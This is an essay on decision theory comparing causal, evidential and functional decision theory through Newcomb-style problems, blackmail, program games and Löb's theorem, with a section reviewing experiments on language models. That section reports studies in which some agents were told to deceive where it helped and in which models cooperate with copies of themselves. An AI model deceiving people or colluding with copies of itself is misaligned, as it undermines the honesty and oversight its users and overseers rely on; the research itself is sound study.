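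Frequencies also matter because a more complex procedure takes more computation to run. The essay *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes a version of FDT in which this extra computation is easy to see. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then searches for links between her own decision process and other processes in the world, such as a simulation of her in a predictor's computer. For each link, she finds the most profitable way to act on it, allowing for the probability that the link isn't real. She departs from CDT only if one of these plans has a higher expected utility. With the two boxes, she reaches the same threshold as Fiona. But according to the essay, the search can be arbitrarily hard in a messy world, and the agent will often find nothing and fall back on CDT.

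Suppose, for illustration, that the search costs one cent per decision and that 1% of the predictors who fill boxes are code-based. Fiona's advantage over Carl is then $8,800 per encounter, so the search pays for itself if more than one decision in 880,000 involves the boxes. If the search costs a dollar, the threshold is one in 8,800. The reduction is useful here because philosophical argument can't establish how often an agent meets such boxes. But the estimate settles only whether FDT is worth the expense. Someone could decide that it isn't and still believe that Fiona chooses correctly whenever she meets a code-based predictor.

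### Differences that need no predictor

According to the third premise, rival procedures earn different amounts only where something predicts the agent from her code. The smoking lesion is a counterexample. Nothing in that case predicts the agent from her code, yet a follower of CDT smokes, while a follower of EDT refrains and gives up $1,000 of pleasure for no gain in health.

The essay against FDT argues the opposite, that followers of EDT do better in this case because they are less likely to smoke and so will have better health on average. But the lesion causes the cancer, and nobody loses a lesion by adopting EDT. If two groups of 1,000 people, one following EDT and the other CDT, each include 100 people with the lesion, then at the usual rates each group can expect 108 cases of cancer: 99 among those with the lesion and 9 among the rest. The followers of EDT would be healthier only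 if people with the lesion seldom adopted EDT, which wouldn't give anyone a reason to adopt it.

It would be better not to rest much on the lesion problem, given the defects already described. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case without a lesion or a predictor. An agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she will then need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose she follows EDT and believes that she takes the $1 unless a ray hits her. Taking the $100 would then suggest that she had been hit and would leave her $900 down. So she takes the $1, and her belief about herself turns out to be correct. Carl and Fiona ignore the correlation and take the $100.

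If the same follower of EDT had begun by expecting to take the $100, then taking the $1 would have been evidence of a cosmic ray, and she would have taken the $100. So EDT's earnings in this situation depend on what the agent already believes about herself. The fourth premise can still hold only if a "situation" includes the agent's beliefs as well as her surroundings. An engineer would then have to estimate how often the agent will hold such self-fulfilling beliefs, as well as how often she will meet predictors.

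Even when the choice is only between CDT and FDT, prediction is a little too narrow a description of where they differ. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten people who can each spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth, and who will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they all know that everyone follows CDT, and nobody already expects the others to vote, none of them votes. Ten followers of FDT who know this about each other all vote, because each sees that the others reason the same way, and each ends up $999,000 better off. Nobody here forecasts anything. The same reasoning can apply to one person over time. An agent who hates exercise but badly wants to be fit has to rely on her future selves to keep going to the gym. Fiona, who follows FDT, goes today because she expects her future selves to decide as she does.

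A defender of the reduction can accept all these cases and keep the same formula by widening the premise to cover more kinds of situation. To compare CDT with FDT, the engineer counts situations in which something depends on the output of the agent's procedure by a route other than the agent's act. To compare either of them with EDT, the engineer also counts situations in which the act is a sign of something it doesn't cause.

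### Blackmail and frequencies that depend on the procedure

A more serious difficulty is that the formula treats f(*s*) as fixed, as though what the agent is like had no effect on how often it meets predictors. This is plainly false in mechanical blackmail, a case Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent would pay.

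Carl pays when the letter arrives, and so does a follower of EDT, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. Fiona refuses. She reasons that if her procedure returns "refuse" on receiving such a letter, the blackmailer would almost certainly have left her alone.

Suppose the blackmailer always recognises a payer but mistakes a refuser for one with probability *e*. A payer always gets the letter and loses $1,000. A refuser gets it with probability *e* and then loses $1,000,000, so the expected loss is *e* × $1,000,000. Refusing is better as long as *e* is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a 0.09% error rate, at which refusing costs $900 on average. They also say that Fiona would pay if the rate were 0.011%, but this appears to be a misprint for 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100 on average. At 0.011% it would cost only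 $110, and she would have even more reason to refuse.

Here is what happens at an error rate of 0.09% to 10,000 people who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse:

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Letters received | 10,000 | 9 |
| Loss per letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total loss | $10,000,000 | $9,000,000 |

An actuary who studied only people with a letter in their hands would find that refusing costs a thousand times as much as paying. She would recommend paying, and her clients would lose more money as a group. She would make the same mistake if she measured how often payers get letters and assumed that refusers would get just as many. What she needs is the frequency of each situation among agents who run the procedure in question:

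V(*d*) = Σ f(*s* | *d*) × u(*d*, *s*)

Soares makes the general point in the MIRI exchange that the design of an agent's algorithm partly controls which bad situations others can put her in.

In this case the actuary could avoid the problem by starting her count earlier. If she counts people whose secrets a blackmailer has already discovered, the frequency no longer depends on whether they would pay, and the letter becomes part of the payoff. But blackmailers also decide whose secrets to look for. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares a case like this to ransomware. An extortionist who encrypts the data of a company that won't pay has wasted the work and attracted the police, so he has reason to forecast each company's response before attacking. The essay concludes that a predictor who acts on what an agent *would* do is another player in a game, choosing the best response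 to the agent's policy. In that case no one can pick a procedure to suit the frequencies in past records, because those frequencies will change as other people learn which procedure the agent runs.

Followers of CDT can attract unwelcome offers too. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, imagine a seller with two boxes, each priced at $1. A buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice with 75% accuracy and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. She therefore filled at least one box, so a buyer who treats the contents as independent of his choice must give at least one box a 50% chance or more of containing money. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so a follower of CDT buys. But the seller probably predicted his choice, so whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the money.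 It is worth 75 cents, and he loses 25 cents on average. If the seller predicted him from his code, a follower of FDT would keep his dollar. Sellers like this have a reason to operate where many buyers follow CDT, but not where none do.

None of this refutes the frequency reduction. How often blackmailers would write to an agent who refuses to pay is still a question about the world, even if it is harder to answer than how often they write to people now. However, the new formula contains "given *d*", which followers of different theories may interpret differently.

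In the MIRI exchange, Soares brings up a case he calls retrocausal blackmail. A researcher has copied an AI system's source code and is deciding whether to release a virus. The virus would do $150 million of damage to both the system and the researcher unless the system paid $100 million to have it removed. The researcher will release it only if he is confident, from studying the code, that the system will pay. The system knows this and has a chance to rewrite itself before he decides. How often would the virus appear if the system rewrote itself to refuse to pay?

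A follower of CDT answers that rewriting makes no difference. The researcher already has the old code, so nothing the system does now can change his forecast, and a system that expects the virus is better off paying $100 million than losing $150 million. A follower of FDT answers that the virus would hardly ever appear, because the researcher is predicting what that same old code will do when it has the chance to rewrite itself. The two could agree about every virus ever released and still enter different numbers for f(*s* | *d*), because they disagree about what to hold fixed when they imagine the system running a different procedure.

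The disagreement disappears if an engineer chooses the procedure before anyone has copied it and nobody has predicted the engineer. Her choice then causes whatever the researcher later finds in the code, so a follower of any of the three theories would expect the refusing design to attract fewer threats. The argument that the choice comes down to frequencies is strongest in this case. It is weaker for an agent that is already running and is deciding which theory to follow from now on, because others may already have studied the agent.

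### Whether the dispute is about formalising problems

Soares's anonymous correspondent in the MIRI exchange suggests a different way to dissolve the argument. On this view, people go wrong because they can't correctly formalise problems that contain very good predictors, not because their decision theories are wrong. FDT formalises these problems correctly by letting the agent choose between outputs of her algorithm instead of between acts. Once the problem is stated precisely and consistently, everything else follows, and ordinary game theorists would get the right answers with their usual methods.

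The correspondent's best example is Death in Damascus. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. Death has predicted perfectly where she will be, and surviving would be worth $1,000,000 to her. Fiona stays, since she will die in either city and might as well save the $1,000. Carl goes round in circles. If he expects to stay, he concludes that Death will be in Damascus and that he should flee, and if he expects to flee, he concludes that he should stay. He can stop only at a belief that makes both cities look equally good. Let *x* be his probability of staying, and therefore also his probability that Death will be in Damascus:

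(1 − *x*) × $1,000,000 = *x* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This gives *x* = 50.05%. Carl then chooses as if he had about an even chance of survival in either city, although he knows he has none. Yudkowsky and Soares add that he would refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death couldn't predict, even though tossing it would give him a 50% chance of living.

The correspondent blames the problem rather than the theory. Game theorists normally assume that a rational player has correct expectations, including about herself, and makes the best response to them. A follower of CDT can't do both in Death in Damascus, so the correspondent thinks it is unfair to ask what CDT recommends. Soares replies, as he and Yudkowsky do to the two-boxer, that "best response" already assumes CDT's way of imagining a different choice. If Fiona imagines going to Aleppo, she imagines Death going there too, so staying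 is her best response to an accurate belief. He also points out that game theorists usually insist that players should defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, while two players who know that they both follow FDT will cooperate, so FDT isn't just a clearer statement of what game theorists already believed.

Soares's argument seems stronger here. FDT differs from CDT in holding that the agent chooses an output and not an act. Anyone who builds that into the statement of the problem has already sided with FDT, and a two-boxer will say that the formalisation is wrong. The correspondent's own closing remarks suggest this too. The correspondent grants that the FDT algorithm is best beforehand, but says that an agent who cares only about her own life from now on should do whatever is best given what she has learned, "as per CDT". Two people could agree on a complete formal description of the boxes,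 the predictor and the predictor's methods, and still disagree about whether she should.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* also denies that FDT and CDT are rivals, but it starts from the agent's commitments instead of the statement of the problem. Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit, before any blackmailer comes along, to not paying. The essay proposes one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, and recasts FDT as the study of what that commitment covers. A follower of CDT could make this commitment without changing her mind about which acts are rational. She would still need a rule for cases in which the other party resembles her without being an exact copy, because which commitments would have been good depends on how much of the other party's behavior would have changed along with hers. The essay concedes this and treats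 the choice of counterfactuals as a separate problem that commitment doesn't solve.

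## How often agents are predicted from their code

An engineer who wanted numbers for the frequency formula could start by listing the decisions her agent will make and noting whether anyone predicts each one, whether the prediction affects the agent's payoff, how accurate it is, and how much is at stake. She would also need to know whether the predictor uses the agent's code or its traits, since both kinds can be equally accurate. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list, for people or for software. Researchers have measured how well language models predict what short programs will do from their code, and how these models play when told that another player resembles them, but how often anyone predicts a real decision from the agent's code is still a guess.

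Predicting an agent from its code is possible, so it makes sense to ask how often it happens. If the agent is a program that uses no randomness, and it knows that the predictor has run a copy of it on the same inputs, it has good reason to think that the prediction matches its choice. Some philosophers would say that such predictions never happen, because they think nobody could set up Newcomb's problem in reality. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) rejects this view and quotes a challenge to describe a complete case in which a rational agent could have the probabilities the problem requires. The program described above seems to be such a case.

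### Reading other people

Besides prediction from nationality, MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives other examples that don't use the chooser's algorithm. One predictor knows how you have acted before, and another paints the transparent box green because green is your favourite colour and you will struggle not to pick it up. MacAskill is probably right that most methods of prediction don't use the algorithm. But the engineer needs to know how often people use each method, and one method could account for most of the predictions people make.

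In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) argues that people can partly see one another's decision process. If faces and mannerisms revealed nothing, poker players would only need to study the cards. Topper also cites the hypothesis that human intelligence evolved partly through detecting others' lies and concealing one's own.

Poker involves both kinds of prediction, though. A player relies on a correlation, much like the predictor with the green paint, when she notices that her opponent's hands shake when he bluffs. If she asks herself what she would do with his cards and chips, she is simulating something closer to his decision procedure. Most players presumably do some of each, and a record of how often they guess right wouldn't show how much they relied on either.

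A guessing game gives better evidence that people reason about each other's reasoning. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33.3. If everyone works that out, the best guess is 22.2, and so on down to zero. Topper reports that 19,196 people played this game in a Danish newspaper and that the winning guess was 21.6. The average must have been about 32.4, so the entrants as a group were about one step into the reasoning and the winner was about two steps in. The game doesn't show how often people predict a particular person, because the entrants only had to predict the average of a crowd.

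People often predict each other from past behavior, but a follower of CDT already cares about its reputation, because cheating today causes distrust tomorrow. A comparison of CDT with FDT should therefore count only predictions that affect the agent in the same encounter, as when the driver in the desert judges whether the agent will pay. The driver's 70% accuracy in Topper's example is an assumption, not a measurement.

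Suppose that being trusted is worth *M* to an agent and that she could gain a further *S* by cheating. If the other person is equally likely to err in either direction, being trustworthy pays when that person predicts her with accuracy above ½ × (1 + *S*/*M*). If *M* is ten times as large as *S*, the threshold is 55%, which sounds achievable. If *M* is only twice as large, it is 75%, which would be hard for someone judging a stranger.

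### Copies, inspection and their limits

Anyone who has a program's code can copy the program and test it in isolation, which nobody can do with a person. They can run it on any input, as many times as they like, and reset it after each run.

A program can also meet near-copies of itself even if nobody is trying to predict it. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, observe that interacting AI agents already commonly run on the same family of language model, partly because users choose from the few most capable ones. They think exact copies are rare, since these would need the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, ran coordination games and found that language models tend to choose similar actions even before they have an incentive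 to match. Similar actions are weaker evidence than shared code, because two different models may have learned the same habits from the same texts. "Common" and "rare" are also too imprecise for an engineer to use in a formula.

Several things stop people from predicting software from its code. Companies usually keep the code private. An outsider may be able to question a deployed model without seeing its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. If an agent decides by tossing a fair coin that the predictor can't foresee, the predictor can know the code perfectly and still be right only half the time. The predictor also needs the agent's inputs. If an assistant's decision depends on this morning's emails, someone who runs a copy of the assistant without those emails may get a different answer.

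Reading code also takes work, and full access to an agent's code does not guarantee a good prediction. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which every program received its opponent's source code. Attempts to analyse the code failed so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played randomly.

Language models have since become fairly good at this kind of reading. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave twelve models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best result came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the class names. When they replaced all the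 names in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84% of the time. The models did worse on programs that use randomness.

These models are now old, so the figures are better read as a minimum for current ones. But the test was also easy, because the programs were short and people had written them to play a well-known game. An agent built on a language model consists mostly of billions of weights. Its owner can run a copy to see what it does, but nobody can read the weights like a page of Python.

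### Program games

In a program game, the players exchange code by rule. Each player submits a program, each program receives the other's source code as input, and the programs then choose the moves. Here are one player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, using the same numbers as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

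In the ordinary game, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only her own. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz applied the same idea to programs. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only her own program.

One such pair is two copies of CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects against it. Cooperation depends on the exact text, so adding a comment to one of the two programs is enough to make them defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out.

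A more natural idea is to run the other program, see what it does, and do the same. But two programs that both work this way will simulate each other simulating each other and never finish. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 by having the program cooperate outright with some small probability and otherwise simulate the other program. If the probability is 5%, a chain of simulations has an average length of 20 and ends in cooperation. A player whose program always defects gets 5 with a probability of 5% and otherwise 1, an average of 1.2, which is less than the 3 she would have got from cooperating.

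### Löb's theorem and cooperation by proof

Programs can also look for proofs about each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for this proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If everything provable from these axioms is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

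Two FairBots each cooperate only if they find a proof that the other will cooperate, so mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles which one happens. It applies to any statement P in a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic. If there is a proof in the system that *if* P has a proof, then P is true, Löb's theorem says that P has a proof.

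This is surprising because the assumption looks like just ordinary trust in the system. The argument for it uses a self-referential sentence L, defined as "if L has a proof, then P is true".

1. Suppose L has a proof. Then there is also a proof that L has a proof, since checking proofs is a matter of arithmetic. Putting the two together gives a proof of P.
2. So if L has a proof, P has a proof. By the original assumption, P is then true.
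3. This establishes that if L has a proof, then P is true. But that is L itself, and the reasoning so far fits inside the system, so L has a proof.
4. By step 1, P has a proof.

Barasz and colleagues treat two FairBots as separate programs, to avoid relying on the fact that identical programs must act alike. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

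1. If A has a proof, FairBot 2 will find it and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. Therefore, if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
4. Everything up to this point follows from the code of the two programs and is provable in Peano arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof.

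Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and they cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same theorem to show that the pair is a program equilibrium. If a player replaces her FairBot with a program that defects, the other FairBot finds no proof of cooperation, so it defects and she gets 1. Unlike CliqueBots, two FairBots can cooperate when their source code differs. They can be written in different programming languages and, within limits, look for proofs in different formal systems.

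The argument assumes an unlimited search, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Later work proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks the consequences in the proof assistant Lean. In the paper, a program called DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof, at most *k* symbols long, that its opponent cooperates. If *k* is large enough, two DupocBots cooperate.

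The outcome depends heavily on which proof the program searches for. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect, which sounds more generous than DupocBot's rule. Duclaux and colleagues prove that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in two programs also swaps them in the result. Two DupocBots with a large enough *k* cooperate, so two CupodBots with the same *k* defect. When a DupocBot meets a CupodBot, the DupocBot defects and the CupodBot cooperates, so the CupodBot gets 0.

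These results don't favour FDT over CDT as much as one might expect. A follower of CDT deciding which program to submit is in the same position as an engineer choosing a procedure before anyone has copied it. If she expects to face a FairBot, she will submit a FairBot. She has a problem only if she submits a program that uses CDT to choose its move in the prisoner's dilemma, because that program will defect and any competent reader of its code can foresee that.

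### Why the best program depends on the others

Mutual cooperation is only one of many program equilibria. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Duclaux and colleagues prove that code-reading adds new equilibria but never removes one in which the players of the ordinary game choose definite actions.

Program equilibria can give the players very unequal payoffs. Suppose one player's program always cooperates and the other's cooperates 60% of the time, except that each program defects if the other player's code is not the expected code. The player who always cooperates gets an average of 1.8, and the other gets 3.8. The first player can't gain by submitting a different program, because she would then get at most 1. By a general result called the folk theorem, every achievable pair of payoffs results from some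 program equilibrium if it gives each player more than the other could hold her down to.

So knowing that code-reading happens every time doesn't tell a player what to submit. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so passes up a free gain. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, and it exploits CooperateBot. Now add a program that protects the innocent. Call it Guardian, and let it cooperate only with programs that provably cooperate with CooperateBot. FairBot and PrudentBot then earn:

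| | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot or PrudentBot | Against Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 3 | 1 |

PrudentBot earns 2 more than FairBot each time it meets a CooperateBot and 2 less each time it meets a Guardian, so it is the better choice only if there are more CooperateBots than Guardians. Barasz and colleagues looked for a useful sense in which one program of this kind could be the best, but ran into several obstacles.

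Glass found a similar conflict in a tournament between nine strategies written in plain English. In each round, one player either splits 60 units equally with the other or keeps them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, determines which by reading both strategies and working out what the first player's strategy implies. The strategies that share only with suitable partners did best. "Always share" came eighth and "always take" came last. The second-placed strategy takes from anyone who shares unconditionally, and the third-placed strategy takes from anyone who exploits unconditional sharers, so the two take from each other. Under Glass's payoffs, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as they lose from giving one. Exploiting unconditional sharers is therefore worthwhile only if they outnumber their protectors by more than five to one. But seven of the nine strategies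 were conditional, and a different pool could have produced a different ranking.

How much the players can see also matters. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who get only partial information about each other's programs. Suppose each player can always replace her program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes whatever move she likes. Then the equilibria in which players submit definite programs lead to the same outcomes as the equivalent equilibria of the ordinary game, where nobody sees any code. An engineer who counted these encounters as code-reading would be right about how often it happens but would overestimate its effect. In simulations, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency led to more cooperation.

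### When looking has a price

Reading code is compulsory in program games, but elsewhere someone has to decide whether to do it, which makes it harder to estimate how often agents are predicted from their code. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can simulate another.

An investor can give money to a trading program or walk away with nothing gained or lost. If she invests and the program is honest, she and its owner each gain $100. If it cheats, she loses $100 and the owner gains $200. For $10 she can first run a copy of the program, and she then invests only if it is honest.

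If all the programs were honest, no investor would pay to look, and cheating would become profitable. If every investor looked, no cheat would earn anything. In between there is an equilibrium in which investors look half the time and 90% of programs are honest. An honest program earns its owner $100 whether or not the investor looks. A cheating one earns $200 if she doesn't look and nothing if she does, which also averages $100. The investor is equally indifferent:

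Invest without looking: 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 = $80

Look first: 0.9 × $100 − $10 = $80

Suppose the price of looking now falls to $1. In the new equilibrium, investors still look half the time, but the share of honest programs rises to 99%. Looking and not looking are each worth $98 to the investor.

With the same payoffs and the same cost of simulation, there is also an equilibrium in which every program cheats, every investor walks away, and nobody looks at any code. Knowing the cost of simulation is therefore not enough to tell how often it happens.

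### An evolutionary test

Topper tried to settle which theory does best by letting populations evolve. In the prisoner's dilemma version, 10,000 agents start out equally divided among followers of FDT, agents who always cooperate, and agents who always defect, who stand in for followers of CDT. Each agent gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. Each agent sees a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. After every 100 pairings, 1% of the agents reproduce and 1% die, with the odds favouring agents with higher scores, and a few agents change type at random.

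Followers of FDT cooperate when the signal indicates another follower of FDT, and otherwise defect. In the first generation they could expect 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and FDT came to dominate the population. When Topper lowered the signal's accuracy to 60% or less, FDT's followers always defected and did no better than CDT's. They began to win at about 65%. When CDT started with a large majority, FDT still took over if there were mutations, but without them the ratio of CDT to FDT stayed at about nine to one.

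Topper ran two other games. FDT won quickly in the transparent-box game, which had a $10,000 prize, a sure $1,000 and a 99% accurate predictor. When the payoffs and accuracies were random, FDT dominated in three of six runs, and the least accurate predictor in those three was right 68.9% of the time. In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, the population settled at 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

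These results show that FDT can spread once predictors are in place, but not how common predictors are, because Topper chose their accuracy and gave every agent a signal in every game. Suppose only 1% of first-generation prisoner's dilemma games came with a signal. Without a signal, an FDT agent would expect 5 from cooperating and 6 from defecting, so it would defect, and its average lead over CDT would fall from 0.7 per game to 0.007. That lead would disappear if running FDT reduced an agent's payoff by 0.007 per game more than running CDT did.

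In the prisoner's dilemma version, too, agents see only a signal of each other's type, not the code itself. Followers of FDT benefit because those who see the same label act alike. The simple rule "cooperate with anyone labelled as one of us and defect against the rest" would have earned exactly as much in the first generation without any theory of counterfactuals.

### Language models as players

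Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner recently had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten independent runs, the two agents wrote new programs ten times, after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The researchers also tracked how much each program used the opponent's code while running. This use was highest the first time and then dropped sharply as the agents switched to programs that respond to the opponent's moves, even though the code was freely available throughout.

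They then modelled how three kinds of agent would spread in a population. Some were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both the non-deceptive and the deceptive agents could form stable populations. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over. Which agents spread therefore depended on the game and the starting population, even with the same model and the same access to code.

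Kundu and colleagues tested something closer to the twin prisoner's dilemma. They told nine models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%, and took ten samples of each decision. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a similarity score, the models divided as follows:

| Models | Response to a rising similarity score |
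|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from no cooperation at 0% to full cooperation, which they reached at scores between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of samples, and then fell back to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected, even at 100% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed its choices at every score |

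With ten samples per decision, a figure like 70% could easily be off by 15 percentage points, but the difference between always and never cooperating is clear. The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly because they thought it would benefit them, not out of concern for the other player. Some treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice.

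Other researchers ask models about decision theory directly. DTBench, which Epoch AI describes, has 537 multiple-choice questions on problems like Newcomb's. Of these, 407 test whether a model understands the theories, and 130 measure which choices it favours. Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation by the AI company Anthropic in which more capable models tended to view EDT more favourably. If that trend holds, agents built on these models may increasingly meet partners who would take one box or cooperate with a twin, which could affect which procedure does best among them. However, a model's answers to a questionnaire may not match its behaviour when something is at stake.

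None of these experiments measured how often agents meet their near-copies outside the laboratory, but they suggest that the agents would estimate this poorly. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the similarity score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which carry no information about how anyone plays. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

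The researchers also computed real similarity scores from the models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. When the score was how often two models' answers agreed, it was low and the models nearly always defected. When the models judged the similarity themselves, after reading each other's answers and reasoning, they gave much higher scores and obtained about 62% of the possible gains from cooperation. This worked well because their partners judged just as generously. An agent that judged this generously among partners who always defect would keep cooperating and getting the worst payoff in the game.

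## Logical counterfactuals

When Fiona considers taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, she expects only $11,000, because she would get that on average if her procedure returned "two boxes". But her procedure actually returns "one box", and a fixed function can't return anything else for the same input. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a *counterpossible*. FDT has to evaluate one for every option the agent rejects, and the fourth premise of the frequency reduction depends on these conditionals having definite answers.

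Ordinary logic gives no way to arrive at the $11,000, because it makes every counterpossible true. In classical logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so any conditional with a false "if" clause is true. The standard theory of counterfactuals avoids this in everyday cases. "If the vase hadn't broken, the floor would be dry" is true if the floor is dry in the possible situations most like ours where the vase stays whole. But there is no possible situation where a function returns something it doesn't return, so nothing can make a counterpossible false. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* uses the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and so presumably couldn't have been fish. Under the standard theory, it is true both that if whales were fish they would behave differently and that if whales were fish they would behave exactly as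 they do now.

Assuming something provably false leads to a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Suppose Fiona can prove that her procedure returns "one box", but assumes that it returns "two boxes". She can infer from her proof that either the procedure returns "one box" or box B contains a round square. Her assumption rules out the first possibility, so box B contains a round square. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz concludes that FDT is doomed if its suppositions work this way, since box B would then be empty, contain a million and contain a round square.

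### Is the difficulty technical?

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical" for two reasons. First, mathematicians reason well enough about unproved conjectures. Second, an agent doesn't need a theory of all counterpossibles, only answers to narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her procedure returned something else. People seem to manage this fairly well, since they often notice that someone is predicting them and think about what that person will expect.

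The first reason covers only part of the problem. A mathematician who supposes that a conjecture is false usually doesn't know whether it is. If she derives a contradiction, she stops and concludes that the conjecture is true. Schwarz's example is the proof that there is no largest prime, which supposes that there is one and then rejects the supposition. Fiona may already know that her procedure won't return "two boxes", but she has to keep reasoning and conclude that box B would probably be empty if it did.

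The second reason is better. An engineer might well build a program that answers questions about predictors as sensibly as people do, without a general theory. But people's success doesn't explain what makes their answers right, which matters when two sensible people disagree about what a predictor would have done.

The agent could try to avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if she used a different function, a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject. Let *d* be the function she actually uses. She works out how well she would do with each function on a list of alternatives, then copies the best one. These suppositions are possible, because an agent could have run another function. But if she imagines running a one-boxing function in Newcomb's problem while the predictor still studies *d*, the prediction doesn't change and taking both boxes looks better by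 $1,000. To make the prediction change with her choice, she has to imagine the predictor forecasting as if *d* behaved like the other function. This again requires her to ask what would follow if *d* had an output it doesn't have.

### A graph supplied by hand

Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally give their agent, Fiona, an operator called "true" that takes any logical sentence and adjusts her probabilities to a scenario in which that sentence holds. They don't know how to define this operator, so they give her a ready-made graph of logical dependence instead. The graph is enough to calculate what Fiona does only because whoever draws it has already answered the hard question of which logical facts depend on which others.

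A version of the prisoner's dilemma from Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, shows how much depends on the graph. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the graph has an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's move, her two options are worth:

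Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

She therefore cooperates. If the graph has no such arrow, defecting is better by 1 whatever the opponent does.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that finding exact copies of the agent's algorithm wouldn't be enough to draw this arrow, because the opponent isn't a copy. They also don't know how to treat an opponent who uses a rough model of the agent and never refers to her algorithm. A description of the world detailed enough to list molecules still wouldn't specify which of them are carrying out which algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares consider learning the structure of these dependencies from observation perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

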